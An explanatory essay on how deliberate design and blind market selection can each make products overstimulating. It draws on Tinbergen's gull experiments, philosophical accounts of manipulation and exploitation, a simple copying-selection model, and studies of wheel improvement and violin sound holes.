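# Deliberate design and blind market selection as sources of overstimulating products

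## What product overshoot is and the two explanations for it

Many consumer products appeal to evolved human preferences, such as a liking for sweet and fatty food or an interest in faces. Some of these products trigger an evolved response more strongly than the natural stimulus it evolved for. Biologists call an artificial stimulus that does this a supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus. A product's overshoot is the amount by which its appeal exceeds the level that serves its users best.

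Product overshoot has two main explanations. In the first, a firm understands a weakness in its customers and builds the product to exploit it. In the second, many versions of a product compete, rivals copy whatever sells, and the product grows more tempting although nobody knows what makes it tempting. Both explanations depend on the idea that a preference can respond to something stronger than it evolved for, and the experimental evidence for this comes mostly from animals.

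### Tinbergen's experiments

Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who studied animal behavior, used dummies to find out which features of an object trigger an instinctive act. At the end of the 1930s, he discovered that birds preferred to brood eggs with exaggerated size, spots and color, according to the Nobel Prize's *Nikolaas Tinbergen* page. His best-known case is the herring gull chick. A newly hatched chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. In a 1950 study, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed chicks a series of slightly altered model heads and compared the pecking. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which hardly resembled a gull (Ross-Smith, 2009, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*).

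The early work was less rigorous than its fame suggests. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test their results for the rod statistically. In an earlier experiment on the color of the bill patch, chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted his data. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran the experiment with every model shown equally often. Chicks pecked most at red, so Tinbergen's correction was roughly right, although he had never run the experiment needed to justify it.

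Ross-Smith repeated the rod test on lesser black-backed gulls, a close relative of the herring gull. In 30 seconds, 31 incubator-hatched chicks that had never seen a parent pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times, about a quarter more than at a card model of an adult head (17.1 times). But in another series, where most of the models had several of the rod's features, the chicks pecked at the plain head about as often as at the rod (20.1 and 22.0 times). Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive objects may have made the chicks peck more in general.

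She also tested the rod's features separately. White stripes on an otherwise ordinary head raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1, while a longer or thinner bill made almost no difference. Exaggeration worked only up to a limit. Rods 3 to 4.5 millimeters thick drew the most pecks, and rods of 10 and 12 millimeters drew fewer.

### Why a response can exceed its natural range

Natural selection can only tune responses to things that animals actually meet. A goose that sees an egg outside its nest rolls it back, and it will do the same, more eagerly, with a soccer ball. According to a biology textbook from Macmillan, selection has probably favored geese that respond to large eggs, but no egg is as big as a soccer ball, so selection never shaped a sensible response to one. Preferring the bigger egg is a good rule as long as all the eggs are real, even though the rule has no upper limit.

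Learning can produce a similar effect, which psychologists call peak shift. An animal that learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a neighboring one does not may respond most strongly to a third stimulus, which lies past the rewarded one on the side away from the unrewarded one. A review of mate choice, *Endless forms of sexual selection*, distinguishes response curves that peak a little past the rewarded stimulus from open-ended curves, which keep rising.

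Exaggerating a stimulus, such as by making it louder or larger, does not always strengthen the response, so each case has to be tested. The intense begging of cuckoo chicks, which grow up in other birds' nests, is a standard example of a natural superstimulus because it is thought to make the host parents work harder. But in the playback experiment in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, cuckoo calls did not make barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, bring more food, and male swallows brought less.

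Even where it works, the reason can be unclear. Almost sixty years after the rod first appeared, biologists could reproduce its effect but could not explain it. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod resembled a parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from below, with the red spot drawn out into a thin mark. Ross-Smith built a card model of that view, and it drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary profile. She found some support for the idea that the rod resembles food such as worms, but she could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

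### From gulls to groceries

In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the evolutionary psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied Tinbergen's idea to human life. Her examples include sugary drinks, French fries, stuffed animals with huge eyes, television and video games. She extends the idea to war, where diatribes about menacing enemies play on an instinct to defend territory. She observes that animals encounter superstimuli mostly when experimenters build them, whereas humans produce their own.

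For human products, this is an interpretation, not a laboratory finding. Barrett argues by analogy that an instinct formed under scarcity, and that people consume too much of a modern product because it offers a concentrated version of what that instinct drove them to seek. The gull experiments compared a natural object with an altered one and counted responses, but nobody has done the equivalent for a French fry and the foods of the savannah. People may overeat because of how the body regulates appetite rather than because a sweeter food sets off a stronger preference. Price, habit and convenience matter too. The analogy is most plausible where a product concentrates a single identifiable feature, as a soft drink does with sugar. It is much weaker for war, which has too many other causes.

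### Appeal, benefit and overshoot

The animal experiments measure how strongly a stimulus attracts, but not whether the attraction does harm, which is what matters for products. Appeal and benefit can be drawn as separate curves over the intensity *x* of one product feature, such as the grams of sugar in a drink or the number of notifications an app sends in a day. The appeal curve *A*(*x*) shows how strongly people choose the product at each intensity, and the benefit curve *B*(*x*) shows how well it serves them, all things considered. If appeal peaks at *x*_A and benefit at *x*_B, a product at peak appeal has an overshoot of *x*_A − *x*_B. A product between the two peaks has overshot only by its distance past *x*_B.

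Popularity alone therefore doesn't prove that a product has overshot. A comfortable shoe may outsell every rival because comfort also serves the wearer, in which case the most popular version is also the best one for the people who use it. A superstimulus need not involve overshoot either, since a product can please people more than anything in nature did without leaving them worse off.

As an invented example, suppose that a drink with *s* grams of sugar per 100 milliliters has an appeal of 100 − (*s* − 10)² and a benefit of 50 − (*s* − 4)². Benefit peaks at 4 grams and appeal at 10, so the most appealing drink overshoots by 6 grams. Going from 4 grams to 5 adds 11 points of appeal and lowers benefit by 1 point. Going from 9 to 10 adds 1 point of appeal and lowers benefit by 11. This happens because smooth curves are generally almost flat near their peaks. The first steps past the point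 of greatest benefit therefore look harmless, while the last steps before peak appeal do a lot of damage for a small gain in appeal.

The appeal curve is the easier of the two to measure. Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, drew such curves for a small African fish that lives in empty snail shells. They offered each fish seven 3D-printed shells, spread evenly around the natural average, and noted which one it had taken after 20 hours. The fish preferred enlarged shells, longer shells and shells with wider openings, and the curves were open-ended. The experiment did not test which shell would have served the fish best. Similarly, firms can measure sales, clicks and time spent every day, but an effect on health or contentment may take years to show and may have several causes. A firm that wants a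 number to guide its decisions usually settles for a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome it wants.

Natural selection may limit how strongly a gull's bill stimulates its chicks. Ross-Smith suggests that too strong an effect would be a disadvantage, since the chick would waste energy on pecking and must at some point turn from the bill to the food. A parent whose bill exhausted its chicks would leave fewer descendants, so the exaggerated bill would die out. The limit on products is weaker because a seller bears only part of the harm that a product does to its buyers.

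### Design, selection and the case between them

In its pure form, the explanation by design requires both knowledge and aim. Someone at the firm learns that users have a weakness, expects to profit from it at their expense, and shapes the product accordingly. This is exploitative intent. (It comes in degrees, from indifference to a deliberate plan.)

The selection explanation starts with variants, which are versions of one product that compete for use, sales or copying. Variants differ through accident, taste and other causes. Those that attract more buyers stay on the market, competitors imitate them, and the next round of variants starts from there. If no one knows why the successful variants succeed, the process is blind selection, and it can move products up the appeal curve even if no one knows the curve exists. Blind selection also occurs in nature. *Fluorescent proteins function as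 a prey attractant* describes a hydromedusa, a relative of the jellyfish, whose fluorescent lures draw strong and aggressive responses from young rockfish, a reaction consistent with a superstimulus. The lures evolved without a designer, presumably because medusae that attracted more prey left more offspring.

Much of modern product development falls between deliberate design and blind market selection. In metric-guided selection, people choose the measure of success but do not know what makes a variant score well. A team chooses time spent as its measure, tries several variants, often in an A/B test that compares randomly chosen groups of users, and keeps whichever scores higher. Any procedure that searches for higher-scoring variants in this way is an optimizer, whether a person or a program carries it out. An optimizer needs a score that responds to changes in the product, but it can work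 without a theory of the user. The gull experiments come close to a small example. Tinbergen and Perdeck measured pecking at a series of models and arrived at a rod that drew more pecks than the real thing, although their explanation of its success was probably wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* is an early statement of the market explanation. A candy bar, he writes, contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment. People cannot taste whether food is healthy, so sellers have less incentive to make the bar healthy than to make it tasty. Each seller gains by being, in his example, 5% more tempting than the leading competitors, and that incentive persists after the product starts harming its buyers. Yudkowsky considers whether sellers might be restrained because players who lose their jobs over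 a game can no longer pay for their subscription. He doubts it, because a game that is 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. In the drink example, competition can make even the small gains in appeal near the top of the curve worth pursuing.

Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrations, and he offers no sales data to support them. Some readers objected in the comments that buyers can foresee the danger. One had never bought World of Warcraft because he strongly suspected that he would become addicted, and he argued that a game would sell worse if enough potential customers felt the same way. Another pointed to economists' models in which people protect themselves well enough by avoiding temptation, unless they underestimate how weak their self-control is. The two peaks move closer together only if people foresee their own overuse, because a product then loses appeal once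 it becomes too gripping.

The essay also leaves open how much sellers know. Yudkowsky calls the tastiness of candy "reverse-engineered", which suggests that someone worked out what the tongue responds to, but his argument about incentives would hold even if confectioners merely copied last year's best seller. Deliberate design and blind selection can operate at the same time. *I Am a Fake Loop* (Hendlin, 2018), a paper on the effects of advertising, describes an environment full of signs "intentionally and unintentionally oriented to capture our agency".

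The process that produced an overshoot affects both how to prevent it and whom to blame. A ban on exploitative intent can stop a firm that plans to exploit people, but it doesn't stop firms from arriving at the same product by copying one another. People usually judge most harshly someone who knew of a harm and chose it, and blind selection may involve no such person.

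## What counts as deliberate exploitation

Many cases lie between a firm that plans to exploit its customers and a market in which nobody plans anything. The managers of a video site may know that its viewers lose sleep, yet make no changes. Those at a snack company may never have considered how much of its snack people eat at a sitting. Whether either firm exploits anyone depends on what its managers want and know, and on what exploitation is, which philosophers dispute.

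### Five states of mind

Each definition below applies to one maker, one product feature and one moment, since a firm can design one feature deliberately and discover the next by accident. The definitions use a common test to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. Under this test, a maker intends an element of a plan if it would regard the plan as a failure without that element.

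A maker acts with *malice* if it aims at the user's loss, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, so its plan fails if users come out unharmed. Malice doesn't require hatred. For example, a betting app that steers its weakest players toward its worst odds earns what they lose, so it would earn nothing from them if they broke even.

A maker with *exploitative intent* plans to profit from a known weakness at users' expense. The plan would fail without the weakness, but it would still succeed if users paid and somehow came to no harm. For example, a phone game's designer knows that frustrated players spend more than calm ones, so the game offers an extra life for sale one second after a near miss.

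In cases of *foresight*, the maker tries to raise a metric, expects that doing so will harm users, and goes ahead. The plan doesn't depend on the harm or on the users' weakness. For example, the manager of a video site makes the next episode start automatically to raise viewing hours. He expects some viewers to sleep too little, but he would be just as happy if they watched the same hours in the afternoon.

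*Neglect* means that the maker optimizes for a metric and has no view about harm because it never asked, though it could have. For example, a snack company adjusts its seasoning until its tasting panel's scores stop rising, but never asks whether buyers can stop at one serving.

A case is an *accident* when none of the maker's aims concern how strongly users respond or whether they suffer. For example, a factory might switch to a cheaper frying oil that happens to make its chips hard to stop eating. If the manager later notices the higher sales and keeps the oil because of them, he is pursuing a metric, and the case becomes neglect or something worse.

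Exploitative intent and foresight are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose the video site's analysts report that nearly all the extra hours come from people who had meant to go to bed. The manager can still insist that he wants the extra hours and doesn't care whether viewers have trouble stopping, but he now knows of no other way to get those hours. His plan would fail if viewers could stop when they meant to, and that dependence marks exploitative intent. The distinction therefore holds only while the metric could plausibly rise for some other reason, and a firm that studies why its product succeeds may no longer be entitled to claim that it merely foresaw the effect.

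### Manipulation as hidden influence

Critics of tempting products often accuse their makers of manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion offers people reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases they know what is happening. Manipulated people don't know, and they act on someone else's reasons that they mistake for their own.

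Susser and colleagues consider hiddenness the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation. Manipulators work by exploiting vulnerabilities, and targeting particular people makes the practice more worrying. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, includes both in the definition. Susser and colleagues also require that the hiding be intentional. People accept that unseen causes affect their choices, but they don't expect deliberate meddling.

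When drivers tried to log off, the ride-hailing company Uber sent them messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!", which played on people's preoccupation with goals. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because drivers could see what the company was doing. They do consider Uber's maps manipulative, because the maps mixed current demand with predicted demand and so misled drivers about where they would earn more.

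This is awkward for products that overshoot, because most of them tempt people openly. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who parade fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. If the drinker gives in, they count it as persuasion by bad reasons rather than manipulation. A candy bar is the same kind of temptation, however well its maker understands the sense of taste. They classify a truly irresistible temptation as coercion, but that is an odd term for selling a snack, because nobody has threatened the eater.

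They have more trouble with neglect. Because it is difficult to prove that an influence succeeded, they focus on "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This standard can cover a maker who failed to expect that result. But a team that doesn't know why its winning variant works can hardly have intended to hide the reason, so the requirement of intended hiding seems to excuse the team.

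### Manipulation as indifference

The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the condition that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk (2022) describes a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why the advertisers do it, yet she starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks the advertisers manipulate her even though she understands what they are doing. He adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's trick would no longer count as manipulation once the buyer saw through it, although the salesman had done nothing differently. Responsibility for preventing manipulation would then start to shift to its victims.

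Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons to do, think or feel it. For example, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if its designers chose them to raise use of the app, regardless of whether they showed anyone a reason to meditate, but not if the designers chose them because they revealed such a reason. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness". He later preferred "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan with great care.

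On Klenk's definition, manipulators are indifferent to whether their method reveals reasons to the person, but they may still care about the person. Parents who trick a small child into going to bed may care a great deal about the child's sleep, and they still manipulate the child. Klenk concedes that very many ordinary sales would also count as manipulative, since sellers seldom aim to reveal reasons to buyers. He can accept this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. But his account covers nearly everything from malice to neglect, so we need a separate moral standard to decide which cases are objectionable.

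### Accounts that require intent

Robert Noggle, another philosopher, ties manipulation to a more specific intention, that of making someone fall short of an ideal for beliefs, desires or emotions, for example by causing a false belief or unwarranted anger. He later revised the account to say that a manipulator intends to induce a mistake. The seller of extra lives manipulates in this sense if she means the near miss to provoke more frustration than a lost game warrants. The manager with foresight doesn't, because he doesn't intend any viewer to make a mistake.

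Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, tests this account on software that runs an A/B test and automatically installs the winning design. A shop owner who uses it may want only higher sales, but the winning design may contain a dark pattern, an interface that steers people into acting against their own interests. Noggle's account doesn't count this as manipulation, because the owner never intended to trick anyone. Klenk's does, because the owner aimed to affect customers and didn't care how, and Klenk excludes only purely accidental influence.

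A defender of the intent requirement can reply that the owner's conduct was wrong but should be called careless, just as a driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at his phone has not attacked anyone. To that extent the dispute is about a word, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, treat the level and type of intention that manipulation requires as a preliminary question of method. But designers and regulators who adopt a definition will look for some practices and overlook others, which is why Klenk compares definitions to searchlights. Those who require intent will search for incriminating plans and may never examine the testing software.

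### Exploitation

Exploitation differs from manipulation in that it concerns what a maker gets out of people rather than how the maker influences them. The philosopher Allen Wood defines exploiting people as using them for one's own ends by playing on a weakness or vulnerability. This need not be wrong, as when a basketball player exploits a defender's lapse of attention or a lawyer exploits a hole in the other side's argument. Exploitation becomes wrong when it involves disrespect for the person.

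Business ethicists have applied this definition to addictive social media. Advertisers pay for users' attention, so a platform earns more the longer people stay, and it profits from two weaknesses. One is craving, which a drug dealer also exploits. The other is that people who have broken the habit still need the internet for work, school and health care, where a phone or screen can revive the craving. The disrespect lies partly in using each person's behavior to find out what keeps that person watching, so that users supply the means of addicting themselves. On this view, the platform treats users' interests as if they did not count at all, which is worse than paternalism because a paternalist at least considers what is good for people.

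The ethicists argue that the large benefits of platforms do not justify the harm, because people could keep in touch just as well without unpredictable rewards, counts of approval and endless feeds. Their case is strongest for users who are addicted, but nobody knows how many are. Using different questionnaires, researchers have classified 8.6 percent of a sample of young Peruvians and 36.9 percent of a sample of Indian students as addicted to social media.

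If disrespect means ignoring users' interests, a company can exploit users by selling a product whose effects on them it foresees, and perhaps even one whose effects it has neglected to consider. Exploitation in this sense does not require an intent to exploit. A stricter reader of Wood could object that nobody can play on a weakness without being aware of it, just as a basketball player cannot exploit a lapse he hasn't noticed.

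The table applies the four accounts to the five states of mind.

| State of mind | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Intended mistake | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | If the maker hides the influence | Usually | If the plan relies on a mistake | If the plan uses a weakness |
| Exploitative intent | If the maker hides the influence | Usually | If the weakness works through a mistake | Yes |
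| Foresight | Only if the maker hides the influence on purpose | Usually | No | Probably |
| Neglect | Hardly ever | Usually | No | Disputed |
| Accident | No | No | No | No |

All four accounts can count the phone game's near-miss offer as deliberate exploitation, and none counts the frying oil. They disagree most about foresight and neglect, which are also the states people fall into most easily when metrics guide selection.

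### When a firm intends what no employee does

Most products come from firms, and a firm's aim may differ from the aims of the people in it. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) argue that some groups are themselves agents, distinct from their individual members, and that this is not mysterious. They draw on social choice theory, the formal study of how groups combine votes and judgments.

For example, a hypothetical company has a board of three directors. The company's rule is to launch a new phone alert if the board finds that users have trouble ignoring the alert, that the extra use will be profitable, and that the alert is legal. The directors vote on each condition separately.

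| | Hard to ignore | Will pay | Lawful | Director's own view of the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the rule commits the company to the launch. The company has adopted a plan to profit from a weakness, on grounds it has formally accepted, even though all three directors would have rejected the launch in a direct vote. Philosophers call this kind of conflict between a group's judgments a discursive dilemma.

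A firm does not deliberately exploit users just because one employee has the relevant knowledge and another has the aim. Suppose a researcher knows why users cannot ignore an alert, and a manager who has never met her launches it to meet a target. Nothing has joined the researcher's knowledge and the manager's aim into a plan. A procedure by which the firm accepts both and acts on them would join them. According to *Group Agency*, an overview of the debate, most scholars hold that a group agent needs a corresponding group intention, but List and Pettit allow that one can form without a joint intention in certain circumstances.

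Skeptics object that this only redescribes individuals' aims. The directors voted and agreed to follow the voting rule, and somebody then intentionally gave the order. Once these attitudes are listed, there seems to be nothing left for the company itself to intend. A defender can reply that the same directors, with the same beliefs, would have reached the opposite decision if they had voted on the launch directly, so nobody could work out the company's plan from the directors' opinions of it. But the skeptic can add the voting rule to the list, since the rule has force only because people follow it.

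The objection may well be right about what exists, but the company's plan can still be useful as a description. Persuading the directors that the launch was a bad idea wouldn't stop it, because they already think so. Someone who wanted to stop it would have to change the rule or a vote on one of the conditions.

### Two identical apps

Two hypothetical language-learning apps have the same price and identical code. Both have a progress bar that fills quickly to 90% and then slows to a crawl, regardless of how much the user has learned. The psychologist who built the first app knows that people hate to stop just short of a goal, and she designed the bar to keep them practicing long after they have stopped learning. The owner of the second app has never looked at its bar. He let a program generate bars at random, test them on users and keep the one that produced the longest sessions.

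Users lose the same evening to either app. The overshoot is also the same, because it depends on the product's appeal and benefit, which the designer's thoughts don't affect once the product exists. Susser and colleagues would still distinguish the two apps, because only the psychologist set out to influence people covertly, and someone who learned of her plan would feel manipulated. But their definition also covers influences that escape notice by undermining people's "usually reliable assumptions", and users of both apps assume that a progress bar measures progress. If the false bar takes control of the decision away from the first app's users, it is hard to see how the second app's users keep it.

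The apps may differ later. The psychologist can reuse her trick in a children's app, aim it at the most susceptible people, or redesign it when users catch on. The owner has to search again, although a program that searches continuously will do this for him. The psychologist could also tell users exactly what the bar does to them, while the owner could disclose only that it led to longer sessions than the alternatives.

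The psychologist clearly has exploitative intent. The owner's use of a random search doesn't establish whether he does too, since he may foresee the wasted evenings or may never have asked about them. In either case, he chose session length as his measure when he could have chosen the number of words users remember a week later, which would probably have eliminated the bar. On Noggle's account, only the psychologist manipulates anyone, but on Klenk's both makers do, because each would use the bar whether or not it showed users a reason to go on.

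The answer is different when selection is blind. Suppose a thousand hobbyists each draw a progress bar on a whim, and one app spreads because of its bar. Its maker has influenced people by accident, which even Klenk does not call manipulation. That changes if he notices the figures and keeps the bar because of them.

A ban on exploitative intent would reach the psychologist, if her notes survive, but not the owner, so firms would gain a reason to leave the work to a search and not look too closely at what it finds. A rule against misleading progress bars would apply to both apps. (Whether the owner deserves less blame is a separate question.)

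The regulator could still learn something from the psychologist's intent. It suggests that she will try similar tricks elsewhere, and her notes identify the harmful feature. With the second app, someone would have to run experiments to find that feature. But intentions are hard to observe, as Klenk acknowledges. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to the user. For the two apps, this comparison is simple and doesn't require knowing what anyone intended. A bar meant to inform users would track what they had learned, and this one doesn't.

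## How selection strengthens a product that nobody understands

In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin distinguished two ways in which people change animals by selection. In methodical selection, a breeder has a goal, such as a pigeon with a shorter beak, and mates the birds that come closest to it. In unconscious selection, people just keep the animals they like and breed from them. Darwin's example is a man who keeps pointers. He tries to get good dogs and breeds from the best of his own, and over generations he and others like him alter the breed, though they neither wish nor expect to.

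Darwin also describes two flocks of Leicester sheep. Their owners had both bred from the stock of Robert Bakewell, a famous breeder, for more than fifty years, and nobody suspected either of using other stock. Yet the flocks came to differ so much that they looked like separate varieties. The two kinds of selection can also mix. Darwin thought that whoever first picked out a pigeon with a slightly larger tail had no idea what its descendants would become. Later fanciers bred for large tails on purpose.

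Unconscious selection differs slightly from blind selection, since someone who keeps pointers may know exactly what makes a good dog but have no plan for the breed. A pigeon fancier, on the other hand, can have a precise goal and know nothing about heredity. A product's history may therefore show whether its makers had a goal without showing whether they understood what they were doing, or the reverse.

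Planned and unplanned selection both leave a recognizable pattern. In the chapter *Selection by Man*, Darwin observes that domestic plants and animals differ most in the parts that people value. Cabbages, for example, vary greatly in their leaves and hardly at all in their flowers. This is good evidence that people selected for leaves, but it doesn't show whether they planned to.

### A product that climbs by copying

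Products can change in the same way if variants differ, those differences make some do better than others, and makers copy the successful ones. A small model shows how much this process can change a product.

Let *x* be the intensity of one feature, and let *x* = 1 be the level that serves users best. In each round, makers produce ten copies of the current product. The copies might come from rival firms or from one firm's experiments. Each copy's intensity differs from the original's by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the copy is as likely to be weaker as stronger. Suppose for now that buyers always prefer the more intense version. The best seller becomes the original for the next round.

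The errors average zero, but the best seller isn't an average copy. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of ten lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. The expected gain per round is therefore

1.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.077,

and the expected intensity after *n* rounds is about 1 + 0.077*n*. That comes to 2.46 after 19 rounds and 2.54 after 20. Luck makes individual runs differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 after 20 rounds, but practically every run ends far above its starting point.

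The climb in intensity depends on all three conditions. If the copies were identical, the intensity would stay at 1. If buyers chose at random, it would drift, and after 20 rounds it would typically be about 0.22 away from 1, as often below as above. If makers ignored the winner and copied the first product again each round, the best seller would have an intensity of about 1.08 every time, because gains would not accumulate between rounds.

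Nobody in the model needs to know that the feature exists. The makers only need to know which copy sold best. They don't need to be skilled either, because the gain is proportional to the copying error, so careless makers strengthen the feature faster than careful ones. Making more copies each round increases the gain, but with diminishing returns. The gain is 0.028 with two copies, 0.077 with ten and 0.125 with a hundred.

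In real markets, a variant may also sell well because of its price, its packaging or the shop that stocks it. These factors slow the rise in intensity but don't reverse it. If the correlation between intensity and sales within a round is 0.5 instead of 1, the expected gain in intensity halves, and the product takes about 39 rounds to pass an intensity of 2.5.

### Where the climb stops

Sales rarely keep rising as a product gets more intense. Gull chicks pecked less at a rod that was too thick, and buyers may dislike a drink that is too sweet. Suppose sales peak at an intensity of 2 and fall off equally on both sides. This hardly changes the early rounds, because nearly all the copies are still below 2 and the most intense one wins. As the product nears the peak, some copies exceed 2 and lose sales, so the copy closest to 2 wins. Once the original is at 2, the winning copy differs from it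 by only about 0.006 on average.

| Round | Average intensity if sales keep rising | Average intensity if sales peak at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 15 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 2.54 | 2.00 |

The product ends with an overshoot of 1, the full gap between the peak of benefit and the peak of sales. Larger errors, more copies or better luck would change how soon the product gets there, but not where it settles. In the earlier sweet drink example, makers who kept copying the best seller would end up adding 6 grams too much sugar, even if none of them had ever measured it. Where the two peaks coincide, as they may for a comfortable shoe, the same process gives users the best version of the product.

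A designer who knows the sales curve can release a version with an intensity of 2 in the first round, while copying takes about thirteen rounds to get that far. Users therefore suffer the full overshoot sooner under deliberate design, but the two products end up the same. If makers only suspect that stronger versions sell better, and their copies are biased upward by 0.05 on average, the expected gain rises to about 0.127 a round and the product reaches the peak in about eight rounds.

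A designer's knowledge can change where a product ends up when the sales curve has more than one peak. Suppose sales fall between 2 and 3 and then climb to a higher peak at 4. Small copying errors leave the product stuck at 2, because every copy slightly above 2 sells worse than the original. A designer who knows about the higher peak can jump to it, which raises the overshoot from 1 to 3. A product at 4 would be hard to explain by small errors alone.

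The model also assumes that the sales curve stays fixed. If people get used to a stronger taste and begin to find the old version dull, the peak shifts toward an even stronger taste, and selection starts strengthening the product again.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

The model assumes that makers can improve something without knowing how it works. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment that tested whether people can. Students in Lille had to make a wheel roll down a track about a meter long as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes held a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle, because closer weights make a wheel easier to spin up, and on how they were balanced, because a wheel that is heavier on one side can get a better start.

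The students worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts. Every student after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. Scores on the test of understanding did not rise, averaging 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the last.

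In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of the wheel, but this made the wheels no faster. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor answered questions about that factor better but did worse on the other, and they tried a narrower range of wheels. In a device with many more features, a half-right theory could keep someone from trying most of the good designs.

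The students did have some understanding, however. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have earned about 3.3 points. They also concentrated on sensible arrangements instead of trying positions at random. The experiment is evidence that speed can improve while understanding stays modest, which is a weaker claim than that speed can improve with no understanding at all.

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, disputed even that. They explain their objection in a background article, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. One of the three answers in the original test was "no difference", and it was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time and lost those points however much they understood.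 Osiurak's team built its own version of the wheel, wrote two tests of 24 questions without that answer, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

The reply weakens the claim that understanding did not improve, but it doesn't prove that understanding made the wheels faster. Students late in a chain inherit fast wheels, and handling one is a good way to learn what makes wheels fast. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, a later paper by Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, contrasts blind copying and selective retention with an account that gives reasoning a larger role. People who reason about a device may tend to alter it in the same direction, as did the makers who suspected that stronger versions sell better. Some critics sympathetic to this view still deny that such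 reasoning is necessary for technology to accumulate.

Makers of products that overshoot may understand how to make the product without understanding why people overuse it. A snack maker may know precisely how the temperature of the oil affects the crunch of a chip, and have no idea why crunch keeps people eating. Osiurak and colleagues tested only whether people understood a wheel, which has no customers, so their study can't show whether makers learn about customers' weaknesses. Decades of frying probably teach a company something about oil, but they may not teach it about those weaknesses.

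### The sound holes of violins

Each chain in Lille was only five students long, but violin makers copied one another for centuries. In *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015) traced how the holes in the top of the instrument, which let air in and out, changed shape. Medieval fiddles had round holes, which gave way to half-moons, then c-shapes, and finally the f-shaped holes of the violin.

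Near the violin's lowest resonance, most of the air flows close to the edge of the hole, so a long, thin hole lets more air through than a round one of the same area. By the team's calculations, the change from round holes to f-holes roughly doubled the power radiated at that resonance. Measurements of 470 surviving violins show that f-holes then grew about 30 percent longer between 1560 and 1745 in the workshops of Cremona, the Italian town where the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri families worked. Radiated power is roughly proportional to length raised to the 1.7, so the longer holes alone would account for an increase of about 56 percent (1.3^1.7 ≈ 1.56).

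To find out whether accidents could have produced this growth, Nia and colleagues compared its speed with the speed that copying errors allow. They reasoned as in the model above. If a workshop has *N* recent violins and copies the one with the longest holes, the expected change per year is

(expected maximum of *N* − mean) ÷ time between generations.

They set the lower threshold at *N* = 2, the smallest number that allows a choice. They consider changes below it consistent with accidental cutting errors. Makers probably planned the changes above a higher threshold, set at one standard deviation of copying error per generation. They assume that a generation lasts a tenth of a year.

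Growth in Cremona was far slower than the thresholds. *Power Efficiency in the Violin*, an article from MIT, puts the copying error at about 2 percent. The larger of two normally distributed errors averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a lower threshold of about 11 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent over 185 years is about 0.16 percent a year, roughly seventy times slower. Growth sped up in the late Guarneri period, but Nia and colleagues found that every rate up to 1745 was at most a tenth of the lower threshold.

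As a check, they applied the test to two changes known to have been planned. In the early nineteenth century, the scientists Savart and Chanot designed violins with radically different sound holes, and both cases came out well above the higher threshold. Their holes also performed worse, radiating about 23 and 17 percent less power at the lowest resonance than the f-holes they were meant to replace.

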